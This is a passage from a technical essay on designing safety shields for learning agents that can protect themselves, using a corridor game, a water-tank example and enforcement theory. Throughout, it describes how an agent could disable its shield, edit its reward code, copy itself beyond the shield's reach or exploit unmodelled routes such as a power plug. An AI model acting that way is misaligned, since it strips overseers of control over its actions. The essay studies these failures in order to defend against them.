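Making the shield unpredictable does not solve the problem, because every shield fails in an environment that erases the shield's region without reading it first. Randomness can help an agent whose memory is exposed. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same content and, from the third step on, gives a reward of 1 only if the new action differs from the one taken at the second step. A deterministic agent always repeats itself and earns nothing. An agent that picks among n actions at random earns a reward in (n − 1)/n of these steps on average. A randomly chosen shield might similarly escape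 an environment that targets one particular program.

Soundness therefore has to be relative to a class C of environments. A shield s is sound for a rule relative to C if no agent can break the rule in any environment in C that starts with s installed. The original theorem was also relative, because it covered only environments that fit the abstraction, but that abstraction described the tank, and the notation treated the shield as fixed. For an embedded shield, C must also specify what can write to the shield, what can write to its inputs, and what can move the valve. One useful class contains the environments in which the shield's memory changes only through its own updates and through actions it has already checked. Whether a particular computer belongs to that class is a factual question.

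Orseau and Ring offer little help with describing the agent, the shield and the reward code as parts of one world. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ stands for the universe we live in. Hibbard builds on this admission to argue that their framework cannot be the basis of a solution. It makes so few assumptions that it can express any way of embedding an agent, but for the same reason it contains no method for computing ρ from observations. Hibbard instead proposes an agent that learns a model of itself from the results of its past actions. Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's framework relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who considers the world from outside and selects an agent to put into it.

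Both objections are weaker for a shield. Somebody selects the shield before the run begins, so it is fair to describe the designer as outside the world, although the designer's later patches are events in that world. A classical shield also doesn't require the probabilities in ρ, only a list of what is possible. That list must still include every way of changing the shield, and the designers have to compile it by examining the machine because they can't derive it from an equation.

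### How embedding affects a shield

Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything else. Each of these features makes a shield harder to build.

A filter on an agent's output channel cannot block effects that bypass that channel. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, illustrates this with the "Heating Up" game. An agent faces a box with ten prizes. Action P takes one prize, and action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but finding out how to perform X takes a very large computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot, so an agent that overheats while thinking gets nothing, whichever action it then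 chooses. Soares points out that the standard framework cannot represent this game, because in that framework an agent affects its environment only through its actions. A shield that checks P and X would also miss the heat, because the computation produces it before there is any action to check.

Soares also describes a real case from 2002, in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nothing in the search specified which parts of the board were meant to be inputs, so it used whatever worked.

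Demski and Garrabrant note that if a large environment contains other copies of the agent, it is no longer clear which channels belong to "the" agent. If a coding agent starts a second copy of itself on another server, a shield attached to the first copy doesn't check what the second one does. The designers can instead attach the shield to the valve, so that it checks every command the valve receives.

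The agent and its shield are both smaller than the world, so neither can store an exact model of it. Much of learning theory assumes realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses and has positive probability. Without realizability, according to Demski and Garrabrant, beliefs can oscillate forever, probabilities can be badly calibrated, and estimates of averages can be arbitrarily wrong. A classical shield can cope without an exact model because its abstraction may be coarse. A shield that learns its probabilities, like that of Brorholt and colleagues, is more vulnerable to these problems.

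A model inside the world can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping the route of a road while the builders read the map and deliberately build something else. A shield that predicted the agent's next action and checked only the likely ones would have the same problem, because an agent that could read the predictions could deliberately choose an unchecked action. The safety game avoids this by allowing for every action instead of relying on a prediction.

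An agent that can reason about itself can usually reason about its shield too, since both are programs. It can work out which inputs the shield accepts, or what would happen if the shield were gone. (Whether it has any reason to act on this depends on how it learns, which is the subject of "How the agent's learning rule affects whether it tampers".)

Finally, the agent and the shield are made of the same parts, and a memory cell behaves the same whether or not it holds a safety program. A rule that protects the shield therefore has to define, in terms of those parts, which states count as an intact shield. Soares illustrates the general difficulty with the goal of making diamond, defined as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. To score a model of the world on this goal, one first has to find the atoms in it, but a model based on quantum mechanics may contain nothing that corresponds exactly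 to an atom. Computers are easier than physics, since their designers know where each file is, but someone still has to decide borderline cases, such as whether a paused or recompiled shield is intact.

### Formal work from 2025

Three papers from 2025 give these ideas more precise forms. None of them is about shields, but each offers something to state about one.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, start from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. AIXI considers all computable environments, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. It treats its own policy as fixed, whatever happens in the world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the last step of Orseau and Ring is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little, and they analyse a more modest change. Their "joint AIXI"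 uses one universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so that it explains its actions by the same kind of rules as everything else. (A percept is an observation together with a reward.)

This predictor can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept repeats the preceding action. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the joint probability the predictor assigns to the correct percepts falls to zero. With a standard correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class they study, whatever the actions. They think this result is unlikely to extend to environments with randomness.

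The simple environment resembles the shield proof's condition that the environment executes exactly the action the shield outputs. If a shield learned its model of the world from a joint record of commands and effects, its designer would want a theorem that it eventually learns that the valve carries out the command, even when the agent chooses commands to mislead it. Wyeth and Hutter's result shows that a very powerful predictor may lack this property. The practical danger is limited, because no computer program can calculate the harmful sequence, and it is unknown whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever produce one. A designer can avoid this problem by writing the condition into the abstraction and testing the valve.

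*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) combines agent and environment in a single probability measure λ, called a universe. For any finite history h of actions and percepts, λ(h) is the probability that events begin with h. The agent's part of the universe is λ(a | h), the probability of its next action, and the environment's part is λ(e | ha), the probability of the next percept. The paper's embedded agent has beliefs about which universe it is in and updates them on both its own actions and its percepts. If its beliefs give the true universe positive weight, its predictions converge to the true probabilities.

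A safety property is a set of bad prefixes, so the shield works in universe λ if λ(h) = 0 for every bad prefix h. It is sound relative to a class of universes if it works in all of them. This definition doesn't depend on where the shield is or whether anything passes through it. But h contains only the agent's actions and percepts, so if the tank overflows while the level reading stays at 50 litres, no bad prefix appears in h. The history must therefore also include the true water level, and the shield's memory if the rule is about the shield.

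A predictor and a shield also need different classes of universes. Meulemans and colleagues want the class for their ideal agent to include all computable universes, since a wider class is more likely to contain the true one. If the rule can be broken at all, no shield can be sound relative to that class, because some of those universes erase the shield and then break the rule. A shield therefore needs a class that contains the true universe and as few hostile ones as possible.

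The paper also provides a measure of how much an agent has in common with its environment. If w gives the prior weights, π is the agent's part of λ and ν the environment's part, the degree of functional similarity is

S = log [w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν))].

Informally, S is the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately, up to a constant. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a standard simplicity prior it can be arbitrarily large, and they mention AI systems built from the same base model as one source of such similarity. This matters for shields whose labels come from a language model, because if the agent and the labelling model have the same origin, a sentence that misleads one may well mislead the other. A large S would indicate that they are not independent. Nobody can compute S exactly for real systems, so for now researchers can use it to state the assumption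 of independence but not to test it.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful formalism for stating isolation. It is about continual learning by agents that are small compared with their world. The world is a collection of cells with one local update rule, as in the Game of Life. Any finite set F of cells has a boundary b(F), such that the contents of F and b(F) together determine the contents of F at the next step. Looking k steps ahead requires a larger boundary. In Life, a cell's next state depends on its 8 neighbours, and its state two steps ahead depends on the 24 cells around it, so influence travels at most one cell per step. If the nearest agent cell is 100 cells from the shield, no change in the agent can affect the shield for 99 steps, but it may affect it after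 that.

An embedded automaton in this world has input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ. One function updates Θ and another computes Y. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, for some number of steps, the boundary of Θ is exactly X, then the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary policy that interacts with an environment through observations and actions. Under this condition, the dualistic picture is correct even though the automaton is part of the world.

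Applied to a shield, Θ holds its program, its table and its position, X holds the label and the proposed action, and Y holds the permitted action. Three of the conditions behind the shield proof then become statements about cells:

- Isolation: the boundary of Θ is X, so nothing affects the shield's internal state except through its declared inputs.
- Integrity: for every input that can occur, the update leaves the cells that hold the program and the table unchanged.
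- Complete mediation: the boundary of the cells that drive the valve contains Y and no other cells that the agent can influence.

The 2 × 2 block shows why isolation in this sense is not enough. If we declare the twelve surrounding cells to be its inputs, the boundary condition holds by definition, but a live cell next to the block still destroys it. The formalism treats such tampering as a kind of input, so designers still have to prove integrity, meaning that either the shield survives every possible input or the harmful inputs never occur. The second can be hard to prove because Life can simulate any computer, so no algorithm can decide for every starting grid whether a live cell will ever reach a given place. Designers therefore have to restrict themselves to worlds where they can determine whether harmful inputs will occur.

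Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the size of an automaton's internal state limits its capacity, so there is always some input-output behaviour that it cannot produce. A shield with n two-valued cells has at most 2ⁿ internal states. This limit is no obstacle in the water tank game, whose 602 states can be numbered with 10 bits, but it becomes one if the shield has to simulate a world that contains itself. Soares gives an example for predictors. A program that considers only environments running for at most t steps per turn will itself need more than t steps per turn, so it assigns probability zero to any world that contains it. A shield that constrains actions aimed at itself must therefore use a description of itself that is much smaller than a full copy. A single bit for "program intact", together with a list of the actions that could change it, may be enough.

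## How to compute a shield that protects itself

A hypothetical corridor with four cells, numbered 0 to 3, shows how one such bit works. The safety rule, G(position ≠ 3) in LTL, forbids the agent from ever being in cell 3. The agent starts in cell 0 and at each step can go left, go right or stay. Going left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Cell 1 has a switch that turns the shield off for good, and an agent in that cell can spend a step pressing it.

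Suppose the designers compute the shield from position alone. In each of cells 0, 1 and 2, the agent has a move that avoids cell 3, so the winning region is W = {0, 1, 2}. The shield forbids going right in cell 2 and permits everything else. It permits pressing the switch because the agent stays in cell 1, which is in W. The agent can then go right, press the switch, and go right twice more, entering cell 3 at the fourth step.

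This run doesn't contradict the theorem of Alshiekh and colleagues, because the run's last step went through the bypass gap. But the shield had allowed the action that opened the gap.

### Adding the shield to the game

To fix this, the designers add to the state a bit m that is 1 while the shield runs as designed and 0 otherwise. Each state is now a pair (x, m) of a cell and a bit, so there are eight states. The system player still picks the executed action when m = 1, but the agent picks it when m = 0. The guarantee has to hold for every agent, so the agent counts as the opponent in the states where m = 0.

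This change of player matters more than the bit. If the designers added m but left the system player in charge everywhere, (2, 0) would be a winning state, because staying in cell 2 is safe. The computed shield would then permit the switch again. The calculation would show only that the agent could behave safely without a shield, which is no reason to expect that it would.

One bit is enough to represent even partial damage, such as a single altered table entry or a corrupted shield that substitutes harmful actions for harmless ones. Any action that a damaged shield allows or outputs is one that the opponent could have picked anyway. The designers can therefore set m = 0 for every kind of damage, and the result is still sound, though sometimes stricter than necessary.

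The designers then run the same backward sweep as before. It stops after at most as many rounds as there are states, according to *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021). In the corridor, (3, 0) and (3, 1) are unsafe from the start, and the rounds go as follows.

| Round | State that drops out | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | The agent can go right into cell 3 |
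| 2 | (1, 0) | The agent can go right to (2, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | The agent can go right to (1, 0) |
| 4 | none | In the other three states, the shield can stay on and avoid cell 3 |

The round in which a state drops out also measures how close that state is to a breach. According to *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014), the opponent can force a breach within i steps from any state that drops out by round i. An unshielded agent in cell 0 needs exactly three steps to reach a breach.

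The winning region now consists of (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Pressing the switch in (1, 1) leads to (1, 0), which is outside the region, so the shield forbids it. The shield's other decisions stay the same.

The finished shield is no larger than the old one. The designers need the states with m = 0 while they solve the game, but they can delete those rows afterward because a shield that is off never uses the table. The remaining table has three rows, one for each permitted cell, and one entry fewer than before. The shield doesn't contain a model of its own program, because its designers only had to know which actions can stop the program from working and who decides what happens next.

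### Integrity as a consequence of the original rule

The rule in this example, G(position ≠ 3), restricts only the agent's position. Because the model includes the shield, enforcing this rule in the corridor also protects the shield, and m stays at 1 in every run that the new shield permits.

This result holds only because an unshielded agent can do harm here. Suppose the designers build a wall between cells 1 and 2, and the agent starts in cell 0 as before. The sweep still removes (2, 0), because an unshielded agent in cell 2 can enter cell 3. But it no longer removes (1, 0) or (0, 0), because an agent in those cells can't get past the wall. Pressing the switch in cell 1 now leads to a winning state, so the shield permits it. If cell 2 also had a switch, the shield would forbid pressing it. In general, the shield permits an action that switches it off exactly when nothing the agent and the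 environment could do afterwards would break the rule.

The wall has to be permanent. If the agent could open a door in it, the state would need a bit for the door, and (1, 0) would be excluded again because an unshielded agent could open the door and walk through. The designers can't treat something as a barrier merely because the shield currently stops the agent from removing it.

A designer who wants the shield to always stay on can add G(m = 1) to the specification. This is simpler to check because the designer no longer has to work out what an unshielded agent could do. But it also blocks harmless shutdowns, such as the one behind the wall, and keeps the shield running after it is no longer needed.

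The extended game also weakens the minimal-interference theorem, under which the shield bans only actions that could lead to a breach whatever the agent does next. Pressing the switch isn't such an action, since an agent that pressed it and then stayed in cell 1 forever would never break the rule. The shield must block that agent too, because it has no information about what the agent will do once it is free. The designers could relax the ban if they proved that this particular agent never goes right from cell 2, but then the guarantee would depend on the agent's internals, and shields are useful mainly because they avoid that.

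### The reward code needs a rule of its own

The reward code does not get this protection as a by-product. We can see this by adding a terminal in cell 0 where the agent can edit the reward code, and a bit r that is 1 until the code is changed and 0 afterwards. There are now sixteen states (x, m, r).

With G(position ≠ 3) as the only rule, the winning region consists of the six states with m = 1 and x at most 2, three with r = 1 and three with r = 0. The shield therefore permits the edit. If two states differ only in r, the sweep removes both or neither, because the same moves are available in both, the same player chooses, and the positions are equally safe.

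The shield's guarantee holds whatever reward the agent is trained to pursue, so it still holds if the agent edits its reward. Turning off the shield is different because it changes what picks the executed action. After editing its reward, the agent might earn the highest possible reward for standing still in cell 0. It would then never enter cell 3, but it would also do no useful work.

If the designers want to prevent this, they have to write it down:

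G(position ≠ 3) ∧ G(reward code unchanged).

The second part is a safety property because a single edit completes a bad prefix. This property makes every state with r = 0 unsafe. The winning region therefore shrinks to the three states with m = 1 and r = 1, and the shield forbids the edit.

The new rule can also make it necessary again for the shield to protect itself. With the wall between cells 1 and 2, the shield permitted the switch because an unshielded agent in cell 1 could do no harm. Under the combined rule, that agent can do harm by going left to cell 0 and editing the reward code. The sweep removes (0, 0, 1) in the first round and (1, 0, 1) in the second, so the shield forbids the switch again. Each added rule gives an unshielded agent another way to cause a breach, which tends to reduce the number of harmless shutdowns.

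The rule G(reward code unchanged) covers only what r describes. If r stands for the program file, the agent can still edit the weights that the program reads or interfere with the tank's energy meter. The weights and the meter each need their own variable and rule. The rule also forbids improvements as well as sabotage, because r doesn't record who made a change or why.

### When the world can switch the shield off

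So far only the agent's own actions could affect m, but power cuts, disk faults and other programs can also stop a shield. The most cautious model lets the environment player set m to 0 at the end of any step. The sweep then removes every state, so the winning region is empty and no shield exists for this rule in this world. The sweep removes the states with m = 0 in the first three rounds, as before. It also removes (2, 1) in the third round, because both of that state's safe moves, staying and going left, can end with the shield off in a state already removed. It removes (0, 1) and (1, 1) in the fourth round.

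*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) describes the same problem for controllers in general. To make a controller withstand disturbances, such as a failing actuator, designers have to let the environment control when they happen. An environment that opposes the controller will then cause them at will and win. The paper instead adds disturbance edges to the game, which occasionally override the protecting player's move. It makes no assumption about how often this happens, and determines how many disturbances the player can withstand from each state.

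In the corridor, the number of outages needed for a breach depends mostly on whether the shield comes back. One permanent outage is enough from any cell. Suppose instead, with the switch left out for now, that a separate program the agent cannot tamper with restarts the shield after one step. Each outage then gives the agent one unshielded move, so a breach takes one outage from cell 2, two from cell 1, and three from cell 0. To tolerate any single outage, a designer can forbid moving right from cell 1 and make the agent move left immediately if an outage takes it to cell 2.

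With the switch back in place, cell 1 is no longer safe against a single outage, because the agent can use its free move to press the switch. The restarting program doesn't help if the switch turns the shield off for good. To tolerate one outage, the shield would have to keep the agent in cell 0, where it can do very little.

*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of counting to games that also involve chance. A strategy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that defeats it. The paper argues that a purely probabilistic model can hide a fragile decision by averaging over outcomes, and that a fully adversarial model can rule out efficient behaviour unnecessarily. In its example, a drone's shortest path runs so close to some trees that one gust of wind is enough to cause a crash, while a longer path leaves room for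 a gust.

Counting treats every disturbance alike, which is reasonable for wind but less so for events the agent can cause. If the agent can cause an outage by filling the disk, the game should include filling the disk as an action, just as it includes pressing the switch. Only disturbances the agent can't cause are suitable for counting or for assigning a probability.

### How long a shield survives

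Suppose the designers have modelled every way the agent could disable the shield, but in each step the shield also has a probability q of failing permanently for reasons unrelated to the agent. If these failures are independent, the shield survives N steps with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 0.001 and N = 1,000, this is about 0.37. The water tank takes one step per second, so its shield would probably fail in under 17 minutes.

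For the shield to survive 1,000 steps with probability 0.99, q must be about 0.00001. As a rule of thumb, the failure rate per step can be at most the acceptable total risk divided by the number of steps. For a year of one-second steps and the same 1% risk, q would have to be about 3 in 10 billion.

Restarts help far more than modest reductions in q. In the version of the corridor without the switch, the shield returns after one step and keeps the agent out of cell 2 except after an outage, so a breach requires outages in two consecutive steps. With q = 0.001, the probability of a breach within 1,000 steps is at most about 0.001, whereas without restarts the shield would fail permanently in that time with probability 0.63. The calculation assumes that outages are independent, but many real ones aren't. For example, a full disk that stops the shield once will probably stop it again after the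 restart.

These figures are upper bounds on the risk of a breach. An agent with a well-trained policy might still behave safely after its shield fails, but the shield's guarantee can't include that, and the Snake experiments of Könighofer and colleagues give little reason to rely on it.

It is also hard to establish that q is small enough. Designers need about 300,000 steps without a shield failure to conclude with 95% confidence that q is below 0.00001. General-purpose methods need much more data. Brorholt and colleagues estimate unknown probabilities from experience, and one of their estimators puts an interval around each estimate using Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how rare the event is. After a run with no failures, it would need about 15 billion observations of a single state and action to bring the upper limit down to 0.00001. For shield failures, designers would do better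 with a bound made for rare events, or with data from many identical machines.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when such interval methods compute a shield from recorded data, every action the shield permits stays within the risk limit in the true environment, with a chosen level of confidence. This guarantee is based only on the recorded data. If the data come from machines whose agents never tried to fill the disk, they contain no information about how well the shield works when an agent does try.

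### What happens to probabilistic shields

A probabilistic shield seems the natural choice when the shield itself can fail, because it doesn't require certainty. The standard definitions need three adjustments, or the shield may permit actions that disable it.

One problem is that a shield may permit the switch because it assumes the agent will act safely afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues score an action by the smallest probability of a breach that can follow it, which is the probability if the agent then always takes the safest action available. They mention the largest probability as a stricter alternative. The smallest probability makes sense for an ordinary state, because the shield will still be there to block bad choices, but it doesn't make sense after the switch, when no shield remains. An unshielded agent in cell 1 could stay there forever, so the smallest probability is 0 and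 the shield would permit the switch. A designer who adds m to an MDP and runs a standard tool would get this result.

The correct calculation takes the minimum where the shield is on and the maximum where it is off. If v(x, m) is the probability of a breach from the state (x, m), then for every cell x other than 3

v(x, 1) = minₐ Σ P(x′, m′ | x, 1, a) v(x′, m′),
v(x, 0) = maxₐ Σ P(x′, m′ | x, 0, a) v(x′, m′),

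where each sum runs over all next states (x′, m′), and v is 1 in cell 3. This is a stochastic game, in which two players and chance all influence the result, and no longer an MDP. Pressing the switch now has a risk of 1.

Relative thresholds cause a different failure. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the δ-shield, which compares each action with the safest one available. It permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the smallest risk in that state, where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and at δ = 0 it permits all of them. This has the advantage of always leaving at least one action available, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

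If the shield instead fails permanently with probability 0.001 per step and the number of steps is unlimited, it will eventually fail, and an opposing agent will then reach cell 3. Every action in every state therefore has a risk of 1, all actions tie for safest, and the δ-shield permits all of them at any δ. It would even let the agent go right from cell 2 while the shield is still working. A fixed threshold with the usual fallback to the safest action fails in the same way, because no action is safer than another.

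Könighofer and colleagues avoid this by looking only a limited number of steps ahead, since over an unlimited future the probability of a breach "is often one". With a horizon of ten steps, pressing the switch still has a risk of 1, but staying in cell 1 has a risk below 0.01, so a threshold of 0.05 separates the two actions. A horizon of two steps would be too short. The agent could press the switch and go right once, which takes it only to cell 2, so the shield would rate pressing the switch as perfectly safe. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the gap between two decisions of the agent. If the shield has to protect itself, the horizon should also cover the time between losing the shield and the earliest possible breach, which can be much longer.

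A limited horizon doesn't limit the total risk. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues keeps no record of risks already taken, and Heck and colleagues prove that δ-shields provide no overall safety guarantee, because several actions can each pass the test but together exceed the limit. In the corridor, the shield has a 99% chance of surviving each window of ten steps, which looks acceptable, but only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred such windows.

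*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) describes a shield that guarantees a limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. The shield attaches a "safety level" to each state, which is the risk of a violation still allowed from there. No level may fall below the smallest risk achievable from that state, so the construction works only if the smallest risk at the start is within the limit. In the corridor with permanent failures, that risk is 1 over an unlimited run and about 0.63 over 1,000 steps. Designers who set a limit of 1% would therefore learn before deployment that no shield can meet it, which is much better than deploying one that starts up normally and blocks nothing.

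Shields that track accumulated risk are useful here because many ordinary tasks carry a small danger to the shield. Suppose the shield is otherwise reliable, but a disk clean-up has a 0.002 probability of deleting one of its files, after which the agent could break the rule. A classical shield forbids every clean-up. Heck and colleagues describe an "optimistic" shield that adds up the risk the agent has taken beyond the minimum and permits only the safest actions once a further choice would exceed the allowance. With v computed as above and a limit of 1%, it would permit five clean-ups, with a combined risk of 0.00996, and refuse the sixth. Their "pessimistic" shield assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, and in their experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield.

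### What self-protection costs

Each bit added to the game's state can double the number of states. One bit for each of the six routes to a shield would multiply the 602 states of the water-tank game by 64, to 38,528, which is still easy to solve. Twenty bits would bring the total to more than 600 million.

Designers can often avoid most of this growth. In the first corridor, all the states with m = 0 were losing, so the designers could have merged them into a single "shield lost" state, just as Alshiekh and colleagues merge all error states. This adds one state instead of four, but it counts every shutdown as a breach, including harmless ones. Jansen and colleagues leave rewards out of the safety model, which in their experiments made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than a full model. Adding a rule about the reward code doesn't undo this reduction, because the model then needs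 only one bit recording whether the code is unchanged, not the rewards themselves.

**Blocked maintenance.** A shield that forbids its own shutdown also forbids the shutdown that an administrator needs for a repair, if the request goes through the agent. A coding agent whose job is to install security updates might find that it can never restart the machine. (Replacing the shield with an approved new version is a separate problem, which "How to approve changes to the shield" takes up.)

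For a plain restart, the game often has a solution. In the corridor, the switch can be changed so that it also locks the agent in place until the shield is back. In (1, 0), the agent can then only stay in cell 1. This state is now winning, so the shield permits the switch without any change to the rule.

Stopping the agent may not be enough if its environment keeps changing. Suppose the water tank's controller needs 30 seconds to restart, and the valve keeps its setting meanwhile. With the valve closed, up to 30 litres may flow out, and at least 1 litre must remain when the shield is running again. With the valve open, the level may rise by 60 litres and must stay below 100. A shield computed from this model would therefore permit a restart with the valve closed at 31 litres or more, and with the valve open at 39 litres or less. Maintenance staff would have to wait for the right level, but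 they could always bring the tank to it.

The new shield forbids the switch because the model includes it, so the protection depends on the model including every route to disabling the shield. Suppose an agent going left in cell 0 bumps into the end wall and knocks out the shield's power plug. In the model this action changes nothing, so the shield permits it. The agent can therefore break the rule in four steps by going left, right, right and right, just as it did before the repair. No observation contradicts the model until the plug comes out, and by then the shield is off and cannot detect the error.

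Learning doesn't remove this dependence. The method of Brorholt and colleagues never adds to its initial list of possible transitions. If that list has no transition from (0, 1) to (0, 0), the estimated probability of losing the shield in cell 0 stays at zero however much data the agent collects. Where the estimate is uncertain, they consider an "optimistic" shield that uses the most favourable probability within the interval, so that the agent can try an action and learn from the result. This does no harm in a simulation that starts afresh each time, but on a working system, an agent that tests whether an action disables the shield may have no shield for the next step.

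The opposite policy is to assume that an action may disable the shield unless somebody has shown that it can't. In the corridor, if nobody had examined going right, the shield would keep the agent in cell 0. If nobody had examined staying or going left either, the winning region would be empty.

When someone discovers a route later, the designers can add it to the model and solve the game again. The shields of Anand and colleagues can handle small changes with less work. They store the winning strategies as a template, a compact list of conditions on moves. If an actuator breaks, they can mark its actions as unsafe and resolve any conflicts this creates. The same operation would remove a newly discovered switch from the permitted actions while the system runs, but this comes too late if the agent has already pressed the switch.

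## Which rules about itself a shield cannot enforce

Even with a complete model of every switch and plug, a shield cannot enforce some rules about itself. In the corridor, the shield could enforce G(m = 1), the rule that it always stays on, because the only threat was a switch and the shield could block the agent from pressing it. Other rules sound just as simple but cannot be enforced, either because the shield has no suitable way to intervene or because enforcement would require an answer that no algorithm can compute.

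### Three conditions on enforceable rules

Schneider describes a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a policy as a test on the set of all runs that a program can produce. A monitor that only watches and halts receives a single run, one step at a time. It can therefore enforce a policy only under three conditions:

- The policy judges each run separately. There is a test P̂ for single runs, and a program complies exactly when all its runs pass.
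- A failed run cannot recover. If P̂ rejects a finite run, it also rejects every continuation. Otherwise the monitor would have to let a bad run go on in the hope that it improved, and the program might stop before it did.
- Every failure shows after finitely many steps, because the monitor has never received more than that.

Together these conditions describe a safety property, which is why monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, as Schneider's theorem states. The rule "Whenever the shield goes down, someone eventually restarts it" fails the last condition, because a shield that has been down for a year may still be restarted.

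Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) that a monitor that can hold actions back and insert its own can enforce every safety property and some other rules. One such rule, which Ray uses as an example, is that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The monitor can enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block each irreversible action at once cannot enforce it, because it can't recall a payment it has allowed, and blocking one interferes with an agent that was about to confirm. Ray proves that letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't enlarge the class of enforceable rules, so post-shields have the same limit.

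The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) includes a fourth condition, which Viswanathan had pointed out, that an algorithm must be able to evaluate P̂ on every finite run. In the paper's model, each run begins with an event that contains the program's full text. Without the fourth condition, "every program eventually halts" would count as enforceable, because P̂ could reject any program that never halts at its first step.

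### A program that must not write to cells 0 to 511

Hamlen and colleagues sort policies by how a mechanism can enforce them. One of their examples forbids a program from ever writing to cells 0 to 511 of its memory, which represent the boot sector of a hard disk. Those cells could equally hold a shield's program and its table of permitted actions.

Some policies are decidable before running, which means an algorithm can read any program and correctly determine in finite time whether it complies. "The program stops within 100 steps" is one such policy. A program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps, so the algorithm can run it for 100 steps on every possible input up to that length.

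The rule about the cells is not decidable in this way. We can shift the memory of any program T so that it uses only cells from 512 upward, then add an instruction that writes to cell 0 when T halts. The new program breaks the rule exactly when T halts. An algorithm that could check the rule for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

A monitor can enforce a ban on writing to protected cells while the program runs. Before each step, it computes what the program would do next for every possible input symbol, and it halts the program if the next step would write to a protected cell. The monitor never has to determine whether T halts, and if T runs for ever, it never has to act.

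A policy is **enforceable by rewriting** if a rewriter can edit any program before it runs so that the result obeys the policy, and a program that already obeyed it keeps equivalent behaviour. The rule about the cells is also enforceable this way, because the rewriter can insert the monitor's one-step check before every step of the program.

A shield can protect its own memory without predicting whether the agent will ever attack it, provided it can intercept the next write. This is the theory's most useful result for self-protection, but the rule must be worded to allow the shield's own writes. If the rule forbids every write to cell 40 and the tank's shield keeps its valve timer there, the shield breaks the rule the first time it updates the timer.

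Hamlen and colleagues count this as a failure, because they hold that a mechanism enforces a policy only if it prevents violations by the program and commits none itself. They therefore treat the monitor as part of the computation it governs. A workable rule would protect only the cells that hold the program and the table, or allow writes to cell 40 when they come from the shield and follow δ. The second version requires a trace that records the source of each write.

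### When intervening breaks the rule

The rule "No program may terminate" meets all four conditions, since termination is a single event that a monitor can recognise. But a monitor that can only intervene by terminating the program cannot enforce this rule, because all it can do when the program is about to stop is stop it. More generally, no monitor can enforce a rule that forbids every intervention it can make.

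Whether a shield can enforce a rule about itself depends on how the designers have built the system. Suppose a coding agent and its shield run in one process, and the shield can intervene only by killing that process. If the agent is about to stop the shield, killing the process would stop the shield too, so the shield cannot enforce the rule "the shield never stops". In the corridor example, the shield could enforce the same rule because it could refuse one action and keep running.

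A shield that can only kill the process also cannot enforce a rule that the system must alert an operator before any shutdown, but a shield that can send the alert itself can. This rule resembles another example from Hamlen and colleagues, a rule that a certain event must come before termination.

This limit almost disappears when a monitor has enough ways to intervene. Ligatti and colleagues prove that the only computable safety property no monitor can enforce is the one that every behavior violates, including doing nothing. The limit matters more in physical systems, because halting the tank's controller doesn't stop the water. The shield therefore needs an intervention that is safe in the current state, and it has one only in the winning region.

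### When the violation shows too late

Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to programs and cannot take it back. When a program declares that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another program. The rule is that a program never uses the resource after declaring that it has finished.

A monitor could apply the rule at the moment of the declaration, and suppress the declaration if the program could ever use the resource again. Deciding whether it could is as hard as the halting problem. Alternatively, the monitor could wait and reject any use after a declaration, which is easy to check. Both tests classify exactly the same programs as compliant. But by the time a program fails the second test, the service may already have lent the resource to another program, so that both are using it at once.

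Maintenance can put a shield in the same position. Suppose an agent receives write access to the shield's disk to install an update, and a supervisor program starts the shield once the agent reports that it has finished. If one of the agent's background processes still has the shield's file open and nothing can revoke its access, a later write may alter the shield while it is running. A monitor could record the write but not prevent it. If the supervisor ends all the agent's processes before it starts the shield, it does not have to predict what they will do.

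Prediction is also possible when the model is finite, because an algorithm can search every position that might follow. The tank's shield does this when it keeps the valve closed at 94 litres.

### Events that a shield can observe but not stop

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), divide events into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent, and ones it can only observe. They prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets these requirements:

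- The empty run complies.
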